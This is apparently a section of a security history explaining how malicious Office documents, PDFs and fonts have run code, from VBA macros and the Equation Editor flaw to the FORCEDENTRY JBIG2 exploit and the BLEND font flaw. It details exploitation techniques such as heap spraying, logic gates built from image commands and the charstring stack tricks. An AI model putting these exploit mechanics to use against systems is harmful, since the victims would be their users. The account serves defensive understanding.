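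Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys information about vulnerabilities from researchers, said in TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default* that history had shown users would click on any warning. Attackers' choice of attachments is better evidence. The email security company Proofpoint (2019) still listed Office documents with macros among the most commonly abused attachments, some 15 years after the default changed. Criminals would hardly have kept using a method that depended on a click if people had usually refused.

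From Office 2016 on, administrators could block macros from the internet completely, leaving users no button to enable them. But the setting was off by default, as Sophos' *At last Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* pointed out in February 2022, so it protected only organisations that knew to turn it on.

### The Mark of the Web and the 2022 block

That month Microsoft announced that Office would block VBA macros in files from the internet by default. The block relies on a label called the Mark of the Web. When a browser or mail program saves a file from an untrusted source, Windows stores the label alongside the file's contents. The label includes a zone number, which is 3 for the internet, 2 for trusted sites and 1 for a company's own network. It depends on NTFS, the usual Windows disk format, so a copy of the file on a USB stick in the older FAT32 format lacks the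 label.

Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* sets out what Office does when a labelled file contains macros:

1. If the file is in a folder designated as a Trusted Location, the macros run.
2. If they carry a digital signature from a publisher the computer trusts, they run.
3. If the organisation has set its own policy on macros, Office follows it.
4. If the user enabled this file's macros before the change, they run.
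5. Otherwise Office blocks them and shows a red banner with no button to enable them.

A user can still remove the label by opening the file's properties in Windows and ticking a box marked "Unblock". An attacker who once needed only a single click from the victim now has to talk them through several steps outside the document.

The macro block reached a preview version of Office on 12 April 2022. Microsoft withdrew it in early July, as Sophos reported in *Microsoft turns off the Office security it just turned on*. The rollout resumed on 27 July, with fuller instructions for files on company servers. Businesses that take updates more slowly got the block in October 2022 or January 2023, and Project, the planning program, got it in August 2024. Office for Mac and the web version don't have it.

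### The case for keeping macros

If Microsoft had removed VBA, many firms would have lost software they use every day. Microsoft advises administrators to find out which departments rely on macros and to ask outside suppliers to sign theirs. Its guidance gives the example of a business application that regularly sends out reports containing macros. On the Sophos website, a reader named Laurence Marks complained that the block would punish "the good guys helping their co-workers". He described the nuisance of pasting a macro into an email as text, with instructions, for a colleague who wasn't good with computers.

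Microsoft recommends signing as a compromise. A firm signs its macros with a digital certificate, and its administrators set every staff computer to trust that certificate. This keeps out strangers' macros, but any macro with a valid signature from that certificate will run, so a thief who obtained the signing key could sign malicious ones. Trusted Locations are a simpler option, in which a finance department, for example, designates a folder and saves its workbooks there. Anyone able to write to the folder can then add a macro that runs without a warning. Files that arrive through OneDrive's synchronisation program don't get the Mark of the Web, which makes sharing easier for colleagues but also helps an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account.

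These exceptions control who can supply a macro without limiting what it can do, an approach similar to the one Poll recommends for services that have to stay powerful. How well they work depends on how well the firm protects its keys and folders.

### What attackers did next

The best-known figures come from Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, published in July 2022. It compares October 2021 with June 2022, counting email campaigns that analysts had examined by hand.

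| What the campaigns used | Change in number of campaigns |
|---|---|
| Attachments with macros | Down about 66% |
| Container files and Windows shortcuts together | Up nearly 175% |
| ISO disk images | Up more than 150% |
| Windows shortcuts | Up 1,675% |
| HTML attachments | More than doubled, from a low level |

The rise in shortcuts was so large partly because attackers had rarely used them before. For VBA macros alone, Computer Weekly reports just under 70 campaigns in October and just over 21 in June.

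The study period covered by the table ended a month before the lasting rollout of the block to Office's main release channel began, so most of what Proofpoint measured must have been attackers preparing for a change they had read about. Some of the decline may also be due to an earlier decision, announced in October 2021, to turn off Excel's older macro language. The table counts campaigns, so a small mailing has the same weight as a huge one. The group behind the Emotet malware probably caused a spike in Excel macros in March 2022, which shows how much one gang's schedule can affect the numbers.

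Others saw the same shift. NCSC Ireland (2022), the country's cyber security centre, warned in June that criminals were turning to disk images, shortcuts and HTML attachments because of the new rules on macros. In *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images*, Wixey reported that Sophos was detecting popular Office formats less often and seeing more attacks that used archives, some of them in obscure formats. The direction of the change is therefore well supported, but the two-thirds figure comes from one company's data.

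Container files were popular with attackers because, in 2022, Windows labelled a downloaded disk image or archive but often not the document inside it. Office treated an unlabelled document as local and showed the old "Enable Content" prompt, which attackers already knew how to get past. Many attackers didn't use Office at all and put a shortcut or a program in the container. A Windows shortcut exists to start something, so it is a more direct form of built-in execution than a macro.

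### Older features that also run code

Attackers had been trying Office's other built-in features long before the block. Excel 4.0 macros date from 1992, before Excel had VBA. Microsoft kept supporting them so that old spreadsheets would not break, and most users forgot about them. Proofpoint's 2019 presentation listed them as a new kind of abused attachment. By February 2022, Microsoft 365 disabled them by default.

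Dynamic Data Exchange (DDE) is an old method for one Windows program to request data from another. A Word document could use it to update a table from a spreadsheet, but the request could also start the other program, so an attacker could name a program that would download malware. Controls on macros did not apply because the attack used no macro. A news story from November 2017, reposted by Vulners, described DDE as a threat the world was still dealing with. A Word document can also link to a template at a web address, which Word downloads when the document opens. An attacker can put a macro in the template, so a scanner finds none in the emailed file.

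Each of these features had an ordinary use when Microsoft introduced it. Together they made it hard to tell which parts of Office could run code, so blocking VBA alone could not have been enough to stop malicious documents.

### The Equation Editor

Attackers could also exploit flaws in the code that parses a document's contents, without needing a macro or a click on "Enable Content". Duqu, spyware discovered in 2011, arrived in a Word document and exploited a flaw in Windows' font code. The most persistent example is CVE-2017-11882, a flaw in a small program for typing mathematical formulas.

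The Equation Editor came from another company, Design Science. Kolsek (2017), in *Did Microsoft Just Manually Patch Their Equation Editor Executable?*, used the program's timestamp to date its build to 9 November 2000. Office had included a newer editor since at least 2007, but Microsoft kept the old one, probably so that people could still edit formulas in old documents. In 2017 the security firm Embedi ran BinScope, Microsoft's tool for checking whether programs meet its security standards, and it flagged the Equation Editor, according to Threatpost's *Microsoft Patches 17-Year-Old Office Bug*.

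Opening a document in a modern word processor could expose a flaw in Microsoft's Equation Editor, a 17-year-old program that most users had never knowingly run. The editor copied a font name from the document into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it would fit. A name that was too long overwrote the data next to it, including a return address. Non-executable memory and address randomisation, the standard defences, would have made this hard to exploit, but the editor had neither, even in a fully updated copy of Office 2016. CERT/CC's *Microsoft Office Equation Editor stack buffer overflow* (2017) adds that Windows started the editor as a separate process, so extra protections that an administrator had applied to Word did not cover it.

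Microsoft apparently fixed the program by editing its machine instructions by hand. Kolsek compared the old and new versions and found every function at the same address, which would be very unlikely if Microsoft had corrected the source code and rebuilt the program. One function had become 14 bytes shorter despite gaining a length check. Kolsek could only speculate about why Microsoft did it this way. Microsoft also turned on address randomisation but left non-executable memory off. Kolsek thought Microsoft could not remove the editor because too many old documents depended on it.

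Microsoft removed Equation Editor less than two months later, in its update of 9 January 2018. By then an Iranian espionage group and the Cobalt criminal gang were using the original flaw, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Kills Old Office Equation Editor Due to New Flaw*. The attention had also led four groups of researchers to a second flaw, CVE-2018-0802, and the group at Check Point showed that it was exploitable despite the new address randomisation. Microsoft's *Equation Editor* explains that old formulas still display normally if the right font is installed, but trying to edit one produces an error message. 0patch (2018), the company where Kolsek works, offered its own patches to people who wanted to keep the editor.

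Microsoft could do this because few people needed to edit old formulas and a replacement already existed. Macros have far more users, and firms would have to rewrite theirs one at a time.

### Office attacks in 2025 and 2026

The two Equation Editor flaws are still among the most common in attacks. *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026*, by the Russian security company Kaspersky, ranks them first among the Windows exploits that the company's products detected most often, more than eight years after Microsoft deleted the program. They also headed Kaspersky's lists for the previous three quarters. The lists count detections rather than successful attacks, and an old exploit takes almost no effort to send. Still, attackers probably expect to find some copies of Office that nobody has updated since 2017.

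Better-equipped groups use new flaws. On 26 January 2026 Microsoft issued an emergency fix for CVE-2026-21509, an Office flaw that attackers were already exploiting. Three days later APT28, a hacking group aligned with Russia, began using the flaw against people in Ukraine, Slovakia and Romania, according to Redmond Magazine's *Russian Hackers Continue Exploiting Microsoft Office Zero-Day After Emergency Patch* (2026). The targets included email addresses connected with Ukraine's central government.

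Attackers have also found ways around the Mark of the Web. In October 2026 Microsoft fixed CVE-2026-96951, a flaw in Windows Shell, the part of Windows that handles files and folders. A victim still had to open the attacker's file, but Windows then skipped the checks that normally warn the user, open the document in read-only mode or block it. *Microsoft fixes exploited Mark of the Web bypass vulnerability (CVE-2026-96951)* (Zorz, 2026) quotes a researcher who counted it as the third Windows Shell flaw exploited that year. The second existed because Microsoft's patch for the first was incomplete. The macro block depends on the Mark of the Web, so flaws in code outside Office can weaken it.

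New Office flaws keep appearing in large numbers. In mid-October, *Microsoft Patches Two Dozen RCE Flaws in Office* (Arghire, 2026) reported about 24 serious flaws that could let an attacker run code. The November updates fixed an Outlook flaw that attackers were already using, according to *Exploited Outlook Zero-Day Among 1,094 Flaws Patched by Microsoft* (Kovacs, 2026). On 24 November, CERT-FR's *Vulnérabilité dans Microsoft Office* (2026) reported another Office flaw that allowed an attacker to run code.

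Microsoft's October updates fixed more than 1,400 flaws across all its products, a record. So far, exploitation has not increased with the number of known flaws. Kaspersky found that the number of newly registered vulnerabilities reached a record in the second quarter of 2026, while the number of Windows users who encountered an exploit fell to its lowest in 18 months.

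## PDF documents, from JavaScript to an image decoder used as a computer

Adobe introduced PDF, the Portable Document Format, in 1993 so that a page would look the same on any computer or printer, which is why a PDF usually carries its own fonts and pictures. The file contains numbered objects, such as pages, fonts and form fields, and a cross-reference table lists where each object begins. Bulky data is stored in streams, and each stream lists the filters that a PDF reader must apply to unpack it. Photographs, scanned pages and compressed text use different filters, each of which is a separate parser.

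A PDF can also contain actions, which tell the PDF reader what to do when, for example, the user clicks a link. Since the late 1990s, actions have been able to run JavaScript, which can add up the columns in a tax form. A script can start as soon as the document opens, as an AutoOpen macro does in Word. But an ordinary PDF script can't read the user's other files or start programs. Adobe reserves such abilities for trusted scripts, including many that come with its own software. Attackers therefore used PDF JavaScript mainly to help exploit errors elsewhere in the reader.

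### How scripts made memory errors reliable

An attacker who can overwrite a return address must replace it with the address of useful code. This used to be unreliable, because the attacker's own code ended up at different addresses on different computers. JavaScript made it more reliable by letting a script create thousands of long strings, each a long run of instructions that do nothing, followed by the attacker's code. Once the strings filled a few hundred megabytes, a processor sent to almost any address in that region would run through the do-nothing instructions until it reached the attacker's code. Researchers call this heap spraying, after the heap, the memory from which a program takes blocks as it needs them.

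A script could also influence which objects were next to each other in memory. It could create and discard objects of chosen sizes to leave a gap beside data the attacker wanted to overwrite, so that the block for a malformed image would be placed in that gap.

In February 2009, attackers were sending out PDFs that exploited CVE-2009-0658, a flaw in Adobe Reader's decoder for JBIG2, a format for scanned pages. An image in the PDF corrupted memory, and a script in the same file filled memory with the attacker's code. Before Adobe released its first fix on 10 March, security firms advised people to turn off JavaScript in Reader. Turning off JavaScript stopped the attacks then in circulation, but researchers soon exploited the decoder flaw without a script. Windows could also trigger the flaw before anyone opened the file, because Explorer used Adobe's code to read a document's details for its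 folder view.

Beer and Groß, of Google's Project Zero, write that PDF attacks were popular in that period because the format was common and complex, and because JavaScript helped attackers. By October 2010, attacks on Reader had "exploded", according to Dark Reading's *What Adobe's New PDF Sandbox Really Means For Attackers* (2010), and Adobe had spent the year patching zero-days.

### The Reader X sandbox

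In November 2010 Adobe released Reader X, which was designed on the assumption that some attacks on the parser would succeed. By default, it opened documents in a sandbox called Protected Mode. According to eWeek's *Adobe Reader X Sandboxing Security Technology Arrives*, the code that displayed a PDF ran in a restricted process that could not write to the disk directly. To save a temporary file, it had to ask a separate process, the broker. An attacker who took over an image decoder could still run code, but would have trouble installing anything that lasted after the document closed.

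The first version of the sandbox restricted writing but left limits on reading for later, so code inside it could still read the user's files. eWeek listed Windows XP among the systems covered, but Stevens (2010), in *Quickpost*, pointed out that the sandbox worked best with a Windows security feature that XP lacked, and warned readers not to become complacent about patching.

Reader XI, released in 2012, restricted reading as well and made it harder for an attacker to capture what other programs showed on the screen, according to Dark Reading's *Adobe builds on its sandboxing protections*. SecurityWeek reported that Reader XI also forced address randomisation on every library it loaded, including those built without support for it. It offered a stricter read-only mode, Protected View, but an Adobe configuration guide lists this mode as off by default.

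In February 2013 attackers got past the sandbox with a chain of two flaws, using CVE-2013-0640 to take over Reader and CVE-2013-0641 to escape.

### Attempts to define the format

The sandbox limited the damage from bad PDFs but did not define which PDFs are valid. DARPA, the US defence research agency, took up that problem in 2018 with a programme called SafeDocs, led by Sergey Bratus, a founder of LangSec. Its teams tried to work out which features of complicated formats people actually use, define a safer subset, and build parsers that accept only valid files.

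This required many real files, so they gathered about eight million PDFs from the web. Many PDFs in circulation break the written standard, for instance because the positions in the cross-reference table are wrong. Popular readers open such files anyway by searching for the objects and rebuilding the table. But each reader repairs files differently, which creates parser differentials. A strict recogniser would remove these differentials, but it would also refuse files that people expect to open.

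The Arlington PDF Model, which grew out of SafeDocs, turns much of the thousand-page standard into tables that a program can read. The PDF Association, an industry body, publishes it. Each table covers one kind of object and lists its possible entries, the type of value each takes, whether it is compulsory and which version of PDF introduced it. By 2021 the model covered more than 500 kinds of object. Work on it exposed malformed files as well as mistakes and ambiguities in the standard, some of which the standard's editors then corrected. The model describes how a document's objects fit together but not the data inside a font or an image stream, so a file could satisfy every rule in it and still contain an attack on an image decoder.

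PDF/A is a restricted profile of PDF for long-term archives. Its first version, from 2005, bans JavaScript, encryption, sound, video and actions that start other programs, and requires the file to include its fonts. These rules are meant to keep documents readable for decades, but the bans also remove most of PDF's built-in ways to run code. PDF/A helps much less against parser flaws, because software must still parse the included fonts and the profile allows JBIG2 images. A later version, PDF/A-3, allows attachments of any type. A file can also be labelled PDF/A without meeting the standard, so a validator has to check it.

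### A picture message that was a PDF

The most elaborate publicly described PDF attack used no JavaScript. In March 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined a Saudi activist's phone and found Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. It later found the files that had delivered the spyware in a backup of the phone. In *FORCEDENTRY*, Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021) named the exploit and reported that it had been in use since at least February 2021. They attributed it to NSO with high confidence because the spyware left a partly deleted database record that they had seen only with Pegasus, and used a process name that they had seen in an earlier NSO attack but never published.

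The name is a dig at BlastDoor, according to Objective-See, a Mac security site. BlastDoor is a process that Apple added to iOS 14 in 2020 to do most of the parsing of incoming iMessages. Groß (2021) spent about a week working out how it functioned. Apple had written most of it in Swift, a largely memory-safe language, but it still called some older parsers in C and Objective-C. Its sandbox blocked outgoing network connections and access to hardware drivers and nearly all files.

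iOS 14 also stopped a trick for finding addresses from a distance. An attacker could send a message that made the phone use a guessed address. If the guess was valid, the phone returned a delivery receipt, and if the process crashed, no receipt came. About 20 messages were enough to locate the system's libraries. After the change, the phone moved the libraries following such a crash and doubled the wait before each restart, up to about 20 minutes. Marczak and colleagues suspect that NSO developed FORCEDENTRY in response to BlastDoor.

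FORCEDENTRY got past BlastDoor through a feature Apple added to make animated GIFs in iMessage loop forever instead of playing once. Before showing a message, the phone passed any image whose name ended in .gif to a routine that was meant to copy the file and change its loop setting. Beer and Groß found that the routine instead decoded the picture and drew a new one, and that it ran outside BlastDoor. The image library it used identified a file's format from its contents, not its name. An attacker could therefore use a file named .gif to reach more than 20 image decoders, probably hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

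Four of the files on the activist's phone were PDFs with the extension .gif. The structure that Marczak and colleagues published shows a single object, labelled as the cross-reference table, with instructions to decompress it twice by an ordinary method and then by JBIG2. Naming the JBIG2 filter was enough to send the data to the image decoder, even though a cross-reference table holds positions rather than a picture. The phone also held 27 copies of one 748-byte Photoshop file, also with the extension .gif, each of which had crashed the process that converts images for iMessage.

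### A page without edges

JBIG2, an image format from the late 1990s, stores pages made only of black and white pixels. An encoder looks for shapes that recur, such as the letter e, keeps one copy of each in a symbol dictionary, and records where on the page the decoder should draw it. Poor encoders sometimes confuse similar shapes, so some scanned invoices came out with the wrong figures.

The format has a second technique, called refinement, to correct small differences between a symbol and the original shape. The file stores the difference, and the decoder combines it with the symbol pixel by pixel using the logical operator AND, OR, XOR or XNOR. XOR, for example, flips each pixel where the difference is 1. A refinement command can also read what is already on the page.

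Apple's JBIG2 decoder came from Xpdf, an open-source PDF viewer. When a block of text used several symbol dictionaries, the decoder added up their sizes in a 32-bit number, reserved memory for that many addresses, and copied in the address of every symbol. A large enough total wrapped round to a small one, as in the earlier example of the file with three sections. The decoder also did not check whether the file listed the same dictionary repeatedly, so the total could exceed 2³² even if the file contained far fewer symbols. A recogniser that checked only whether the file was complete could have accepted such a file.

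Left alone, the decoder would have copied more than 32 gigabytes and crashed. The attackers had arranged memory so that it stopped much sooner:

1. The first addresses past the end of the block landed in the decoder's own list of the file's segments. They replaced entries for symbol dictionaries with entries for bitmaps.
2. The next few bytes landed on the object that described the current page.
3. The decoder then looked up the next dictionary in its damaged list, found a bitmap, and skipped it. It skipped the rest in the same way, so the copying ended.

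Newer iPhones sign certain addresses so that the processor can detect a forged one. The signatures didn't help here, because each bitmap was a genuine object and its signed addresses were valid.

Three 8-byte addresses overwrote exactly the first 24 bytes of the page object. Those bytes had held an 8-byte address followed by four 4-byte numbers for the page's segment number, width, height and line length. On an iPhone such addresses usually lie between 2³² and 2³³, so the upper half of each is 1 and the lower half varies. iPhones store the lower half first, so the upper halves landed on the width and line length, setting both to 1. A lower half landed on the height, which became an unpredictable number between about a million and four billion.

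The decoder used the height to check whether a drawing command stayed on the page. With such a large height, commands could read and write far beyond the memory that held the page's pixels. The attackers had placed those pixels a short distance before the page object in memory, so drawing commands could rewrite the page's width, height and line length. By choosing new values, the attackers could reach memory at any distance from the page.

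### Logic gates made of drawing commands

To get round address randomisation, the exploit still had to search memory and calculate addresses on the phone. In a browser or an old version of Adobe Reader, a script would have done this. Apple's PDF parser doesn't appear to run JavaScript, and its JBIG2 decoder goes through a file's commands only once, in order.

The exploit used JBIG2's refinement operators to compute. On a one-pixel area, an operator combines two bits, and because the page's bounds no longer applied, those bits could be anywhere in reachable memory. The important operation was NAND, which gives 0 only if both inputs are 1. JBIG2 has no NAND operator, but AND followed by XOR with 1 has the same effect.

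| A | B | A AND B | (A AND B) XOR 1, which equals A NAND B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates alone. Feeding the same bit into both inputs of a NAND gate flips it, which gives NOT. A NAND followed by a NOT gives AND, and a NAND whose inputs both pass through NOT first gives OR. JBIG2 already supplies AND, OR and XOR, so the attackers didn't need to build those operations from NAND gates.

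Such gates can be combined to perform a computer's operations, such as addition. A standard circuit for adding two bits and a carry from the previous column uses two XORs, two ANDs and an OR. Sixty-four of these circuits in a row add two 64-bit numbers, which takes 320 operations if each command handles one bit. The decoder could not go back and repeat a command, so the file had to contain every command for every addition.

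FORCEDENTRY's file contained more than 70,000 such commands. Beer and Groß found that the commands formed a small computer with registers (places to hold numbers), a 64-bit adder and a comparator, which the exploit used to search memory and calculate addresses. They call the format Turing-complete, which is slightly loose, because a fixed list of commands that runs only once can't loop indefinitely. Dullien argued that a weird machine should be judged by whether it can break a security property, and this one could do that without unlimited looping.

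Without the memory flaw, the same 70,000 commands could only have changed pixels inside the page, producing an odd picture or an error. The overflow let them act on the rest of the program's memory. In Dullien's terms, arranging the memory was the setup, the overflow was the instantiation, and the drawing commands were the program. JBIG2's designers had included the operators to make scans smaller, and a reviewer checking the format for scripting features would have found none.

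### Out of the sandbox

The small computer only had to make the phone rebuild and evaluate an object hidden in the image data, as Beer and Groß explain in their analysis of the second stage. The object was an expression of the kind Apple's programmers use to filter lists, for example to pick out names beginning with "t". In 2007 Apple had extended these expressions so that they could call almost any function in its libraries, which made the query language close to a scripting language, so the attackers didn't need to run any machine instructions of their own.

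The process that decoded the picture had a sandbox too, but it could send objects to CommCenter, a process that handles the phone's mobile service. One of CommCenter's functions accepted nearly any object. As a partial safeguard, Apple had disabled expressions rebuilt from messages until some code declared them safe. The attackers wrapped their expression in an object from a library for prototype settings screens, and that library's code enabled and evaluated the expression without checking what it did. CommCenter didn't normally load this library, so the attackers included a speech-synthesis voice in the same message, which made CommCenter load a chain of libraries ending with the one they needed.

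Once outside the sandbox, the exploit sent the phone's model and software version to a server, then downloaded, decrypted and ran the next stage. It also deleted the .gif file that had delivered it.

No step of the escape corrupted memory, so signed addresses did not stop it, and memory tagging, a hardware feature that detects many stray reads and writes, would not stop it either. Beer and Groß considered the escape more reliable than almost any memory exploit, and expected attackers to use such logic errors more as memory defences improved.

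A sandboxed process can still ask more privileged services, such as CommCenter and Adobe's broker, to act for it, so the code in those services becomes part of the attack surface. Beer and Groß want the code that a sandboxed process can reach to be "minimal, enumerable and reviewable". On Apple's system, the available functions could be listed because developers had to declare each one. Reviewing them was harder, because a function that accepts a general type of object also accepts every more specific type, which exposes the code that rebuilds those objects.

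Apple responded in several steps:

- On 13 September 2021, six days after Citizen Lab had sent it the files, iOS 14.8 fixed the overflow. Apple (2021) described the fix as "improved input validation".
- On 20 September, iOS 15.0 moved the decoding of GIFs entirely into BlastDoor.
- On 25 October, iOS 15.1 stopped expressions from creating or destroying objects, among other limits, and restricted the settings-screen code that had switched the attackers' expression on.
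- On 26 October, iOS 14.8.1 reduced the number of image formats that the old GIF routine could reach on phones that had not moved to iOS 15.

Only the first of these corrected the programming error in the decoder. The others were probably more useful in the long run, because they would also hinder an attack that used a different decoder flaw. They didn't end zero-click attacks on iMessage, however. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) describes a 2023 attack that hid malicious images in attachments for Apple's ticket and boarding-pass system.

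### PDF attacks in 2025 and 2026

Attackers still use JavaScript against Adobe Reader. On 7 April 2026 EXPMON (2026), an exploit-detection service run by the researcher Haifei Li, reported a PDF containing an exploit that worked against the newest version of Reader. Its main script was hidden in the value of a form button. When the document opened, the script called functions that only trusted scripts should be able to use. It collected details such as the computer's language, the Reader version and the PDF's location, sent them to a server, and requested more JavaScript to run.

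The server never sent Li a further exploit, perhaps because it sent them only to selected victims. Li then changed the script to contact his own server. Reader ran the code that this server returned, and Li also got it to send out an image from a Windows system folder. The script could read any file that the sandboxed process could read, so the attackers could steal data without escaping the sandbox. According to The Hacker News (2026), a copy named "Invoice540.pdf" reached VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, on 28 November 2025. Adobe (2026) released a fix for the flaw, CVE-2026-34621, on 11 April and confirmed that attackers were exploiting it.

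Help Net Security's *Adobe issues emergency fix for Acrobat Reader flaw exploited in the wild* classifies the flaw as prototype pollution, in which an attacker adds or changes properties of a program's JavaScript objects. These objects inherit properties from shared templates called prototypes. STAR Labs' *Three Bugs Walk Into a PDF* (2026) traces the error to one of Adobe's own trusted scripts, which used a variable without declaring it, so JavaScript looked for the name elsewhere, including in a template the attacker could alter. The script then used an object supplied by the attacker, which led Reader to register the attacker's functions as trusted. Adobe fixed the error with a single line that declared the variable.

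A second update, released within days, changed a trusted script that had built JavaScript from the names of buttons and run it, so any code in a button's name could run too. In Poll's classification this is a forwarding flaw, and Adobe fixed it much as Poll recommends, by passing the name only as data. Other trusted scripts had relied on a document's path being text, but an attacker could replace the path with an object that had its own functions. STAR Labs could not be sure that these fixes matched the two further CVE numbers that Adobe had announced. None of the three errors involved memory corruption, so a PDF reader written in Rust could have had all of them.

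A report in Security Point Break (2026) suggests that someone knew of a Reader flaw long before the April patches. Exodus, a company that researches vulnerabilities, dated the discovery to February 2025 and thought the flaw was probably one of three that Adobe fixed 14 months later, but did not confirm the match. Exodus said that the exploit could get past non-executable memory and address randomisation in the 32-bit version of Reader. An attack on the 64-bit version would still have to defeat a hardened memory allocator.

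Adobe's September 2026 update fixed 32 flaws in Acrobat and Reader, 21 of them critical, according to Security NEXT's *「Adobe Acrobat/Reader」にセキュリティ更新* (2026). One was another case of prototype pollution. The update also fixed a new error in how Reader handles JBIG2, 17 years after the 2009 attacks. Zero Day Initiative's *Adobe Acrobat Reader DC JBIG2 File Parsing Out-Of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) explains that a malformed image could make Reader read past the end of a block of memory. This can leak memory addresses, but an attacker would need a second flaw to run code.

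## Fonts and the programs inside them

Early personal computers used bitmap fonts, which stored a separate grid of dots for each letter at each size. In 1984 Adobe introduced outline fonts, which store a letter's lines and curves so that software can draw it at any size. Software needs instructions to draw the curves and more instructions to keep the letters legible on a coarse screen, so the main outline formats let a font contain programs. In *One font vulnerability to rule them all* (2015), Jurczyk of Google's Project Zero ranked fonts among the best imaginable ways to attack a computer. The formats are complicated, programmers wrote most of the code for them decades ago in C or C++, and any document or website can deliver a font.

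A font's programs are a restricted form of built-in execution. They can do arithmetic and move points, but they have no instruction for opening a file or starting another program. They become dangerous when an error in the interpreter lets them work on memory outside the font, as with the drawing commands in FORCEDENTRY's image.

### How a font draws a letter

Adobe's Type 1 fonts use a subset of PostScript, the company's language for describing pages. Each letter or symbol has its own program, called a charstring, which runs on a stack machine. The machine keeps the numbers it is working on in a pile called the operand stack. It puts each number it reads from the charstring on top of the pile, and each instruction removes the numbers it needs and sometimes puts a result back.

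Jurczyk prints the charstring for one font's @ sign. Five consecutive items from it work like this:

| Next item | Operand stack afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 312 | 312 | None yet |
| 212 | 312, 212 | None yet |
| rmoveto | Empty | Moves the pen 312 units right and 212 up without drawing |
| −95 | −95 | None yet |
| hlineto | Empty | Draws a line 95 units to the left |

Type 2 charstrings, which many of today's OpenType fonts use, added more general instructions. If the stack holds 7 and 5, "sub" replaces them with their difference, 2. The instructions "put" and "get" move numbers between the stack and a separate store called the transient array.

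Apple released a competing format, TrueType, in 1991 and licensed it to Microsoft for free. TrueType stores the outline as plain data and uses programs to adjust it, a process called hinting. At a small size, each upright stroke of an "m" might be 1.4 pixels wide, so one stroke could fill one column of pixels and the next could fill two. A hinting program, written in a Turing-complete language, moves the outline's points so that the strokes match. Sharp modern screens rarely need hinting, but Perry explains in *Swift at Apple* that some fonts still in use are hard to read without it, so Apple continues to support it.

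### Font programs in the Windows kernel

In 1996 Microsoft moved much of Windows NT's graphics system into the kernel, because switching to a separate graphics process every time a program drew something was slow. The font code moved too, including Microsoft's TrueType interpreter. Adobe's driver for Type 1 and OpenType fonts, ATMFD, also ran in the kernel, and Windows has included it by default since Windows 2000.

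Running the programs inside fonts was less risky when people installed fonts from disks they had bought. According to Perry, TrueType fonts could be embedded in PDFs from 1994 and in web pages from 2008, so a stranger could supply the font. An attacker who took over the font interpreter in the Windows kernel controlled the whole computer, even if the program displaying the document was restricted.

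The 2011 spyware Duqu infected computers through a TrueType font in a Word document. A flaw in the Windows kernel's font code, CVE-2011-3402, let the attackers run their own instructions in the kernel, so they didn't need a macro, or a second flaw to gain higher privileges. Microsoft fixed the flaw in December 2011.

In the same year a hacker known as comex used a Type 1 font to jailbreak iPhones, removing Apple's limits on what software they could run. Owners visited a web page that opened a PDF containing the font. The font exploited a flaw in FreeType, an open-source font library, which mishandled a negative number in a charstring. Many owners welcomed the jailbreak, but spies could have used the same flaw to install software that owners didn't want.

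### The BLEND flaw

The best-known font flaw Jurczyk found is in an instruction called "blend", which was used for Multiple Master fonts. Adobe introduced these fonts in 1991 as an extension of Type 1. They contain two or more designs of the same typeface and let software calculate the styles in between. If a stroke is 40 units wide in the light design and 120 in the bold one, it is 80 units wide in a style halfway between them. Hardly anyone used the feature, and only a handful of these fonts ever appeared, most of them from Adobe. Adobe added "blend" to the Type 2 specification in May 1998 to do this calculation and removed it in March 2000, but the interpreters in Adobe Reader and Windows continued to support it.

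The instruction first takes a number *n* from the operand stack, which says how many values to blend. If the font has *k* designs, "blend" then takes *k* × *n* numbers and puts *n* results back. The stack becomes shorter, so the interpreter moves its stack pointer, which records where the top of the stack is, back by

*n* × (*k* − 1) × 4 bytes.

Before blending, the interpreter checked that the pointer was inside the stack, that the stack held at least one number, that it held enough numbers to blend, and that the results would fit. But *n* is a signed 16-bit number, so it can be as low as −32,768, and the 32-bit versions didn't reject negative values. With two designs and an *n* of −100, the formula moves the pointer forward by 400 bytes, past the end of the operand stack, which is only 192 bytes long.

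The interpreter's check before each instruction also failed to catch the error. It tested whether the pointer had dropped below the start of the stack, but not whether it had passed the end. The charstring therefore kept running with its pointer in memory used for something else.

That memory was the thread's stack, where a program keeps the working data and return addresses of the routines it is running. The interpreter also stored its operand stack there, as a local array. By choosing *n*, an attacker could place the pointer at almost any nearby return address and use the font's instructions to operate on that address. With 16 designs, the most the format allows, the pointer could move nearly two megabytes.

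### How a font's arithmetic defeated the defences

A font still couldn't directly write a number of its choice over a return address, because instructions that lengthen the stack, including the one that adds a number to it, checked the upper limit. Jurczyk found 11 instructions that write to the stack without lengthening it and skipped this check, which they wouldn't have needed if the pointer had been correct. One of them was "get", which treats the number at the top of the stack as a position in the transient array and replaces it with the value stored there. The attacker could fill the array, but didn't know what number was already on the thread's stack, so didn't know which position "get" would use.

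Taking five square roots solved the problem, because the whole part of the result is 0 or 1 whatever the starting number. Starting from 30,000, for example, the successive roots are about 173.2, 13.2, 3.6, 1.9 and 1.4. The font could therefore store the required value in both positions 0 and 1, move the pointer to its target, take five square roots and run "get", which would return the right value from either position.

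A similar trick copied numbers out of the thread's stack. The font set positions 0 and 1 to zero, used "put" to copy an unknown number into one of them, and added their values to recover the number.

Once a font could read and write the thread's stack, it could get round address randomisation by reading one address in Reader's libraries and using it to calculate the addresses of useful pieces of code. It then wrote those addresses onto the stack as a return-oriented program, which got round non-executable memory. Many programs also place a secret value, called a stack cookie, before a return address to detect overruns. The font's pointer jumped over the cookies, so they remained unchanged.

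The attack involved no guessing, so it worked every time on the version of Reader it was written for. It was also an unusually convenient weird machine, because Adobe had already designed and documented its instructions.

### The same flaw in Reader and Windows

Code running in Reader's sandbox could still send Windows requests to draw text. Those requests reached ATMFD, a kernel driver with the same flaw. Jurczyk built a PDF that exploited the flaw twice on 32-bit Windows 8.1, first to take over Reader and then to take over the kernel and remove the sandbox's restrictions.

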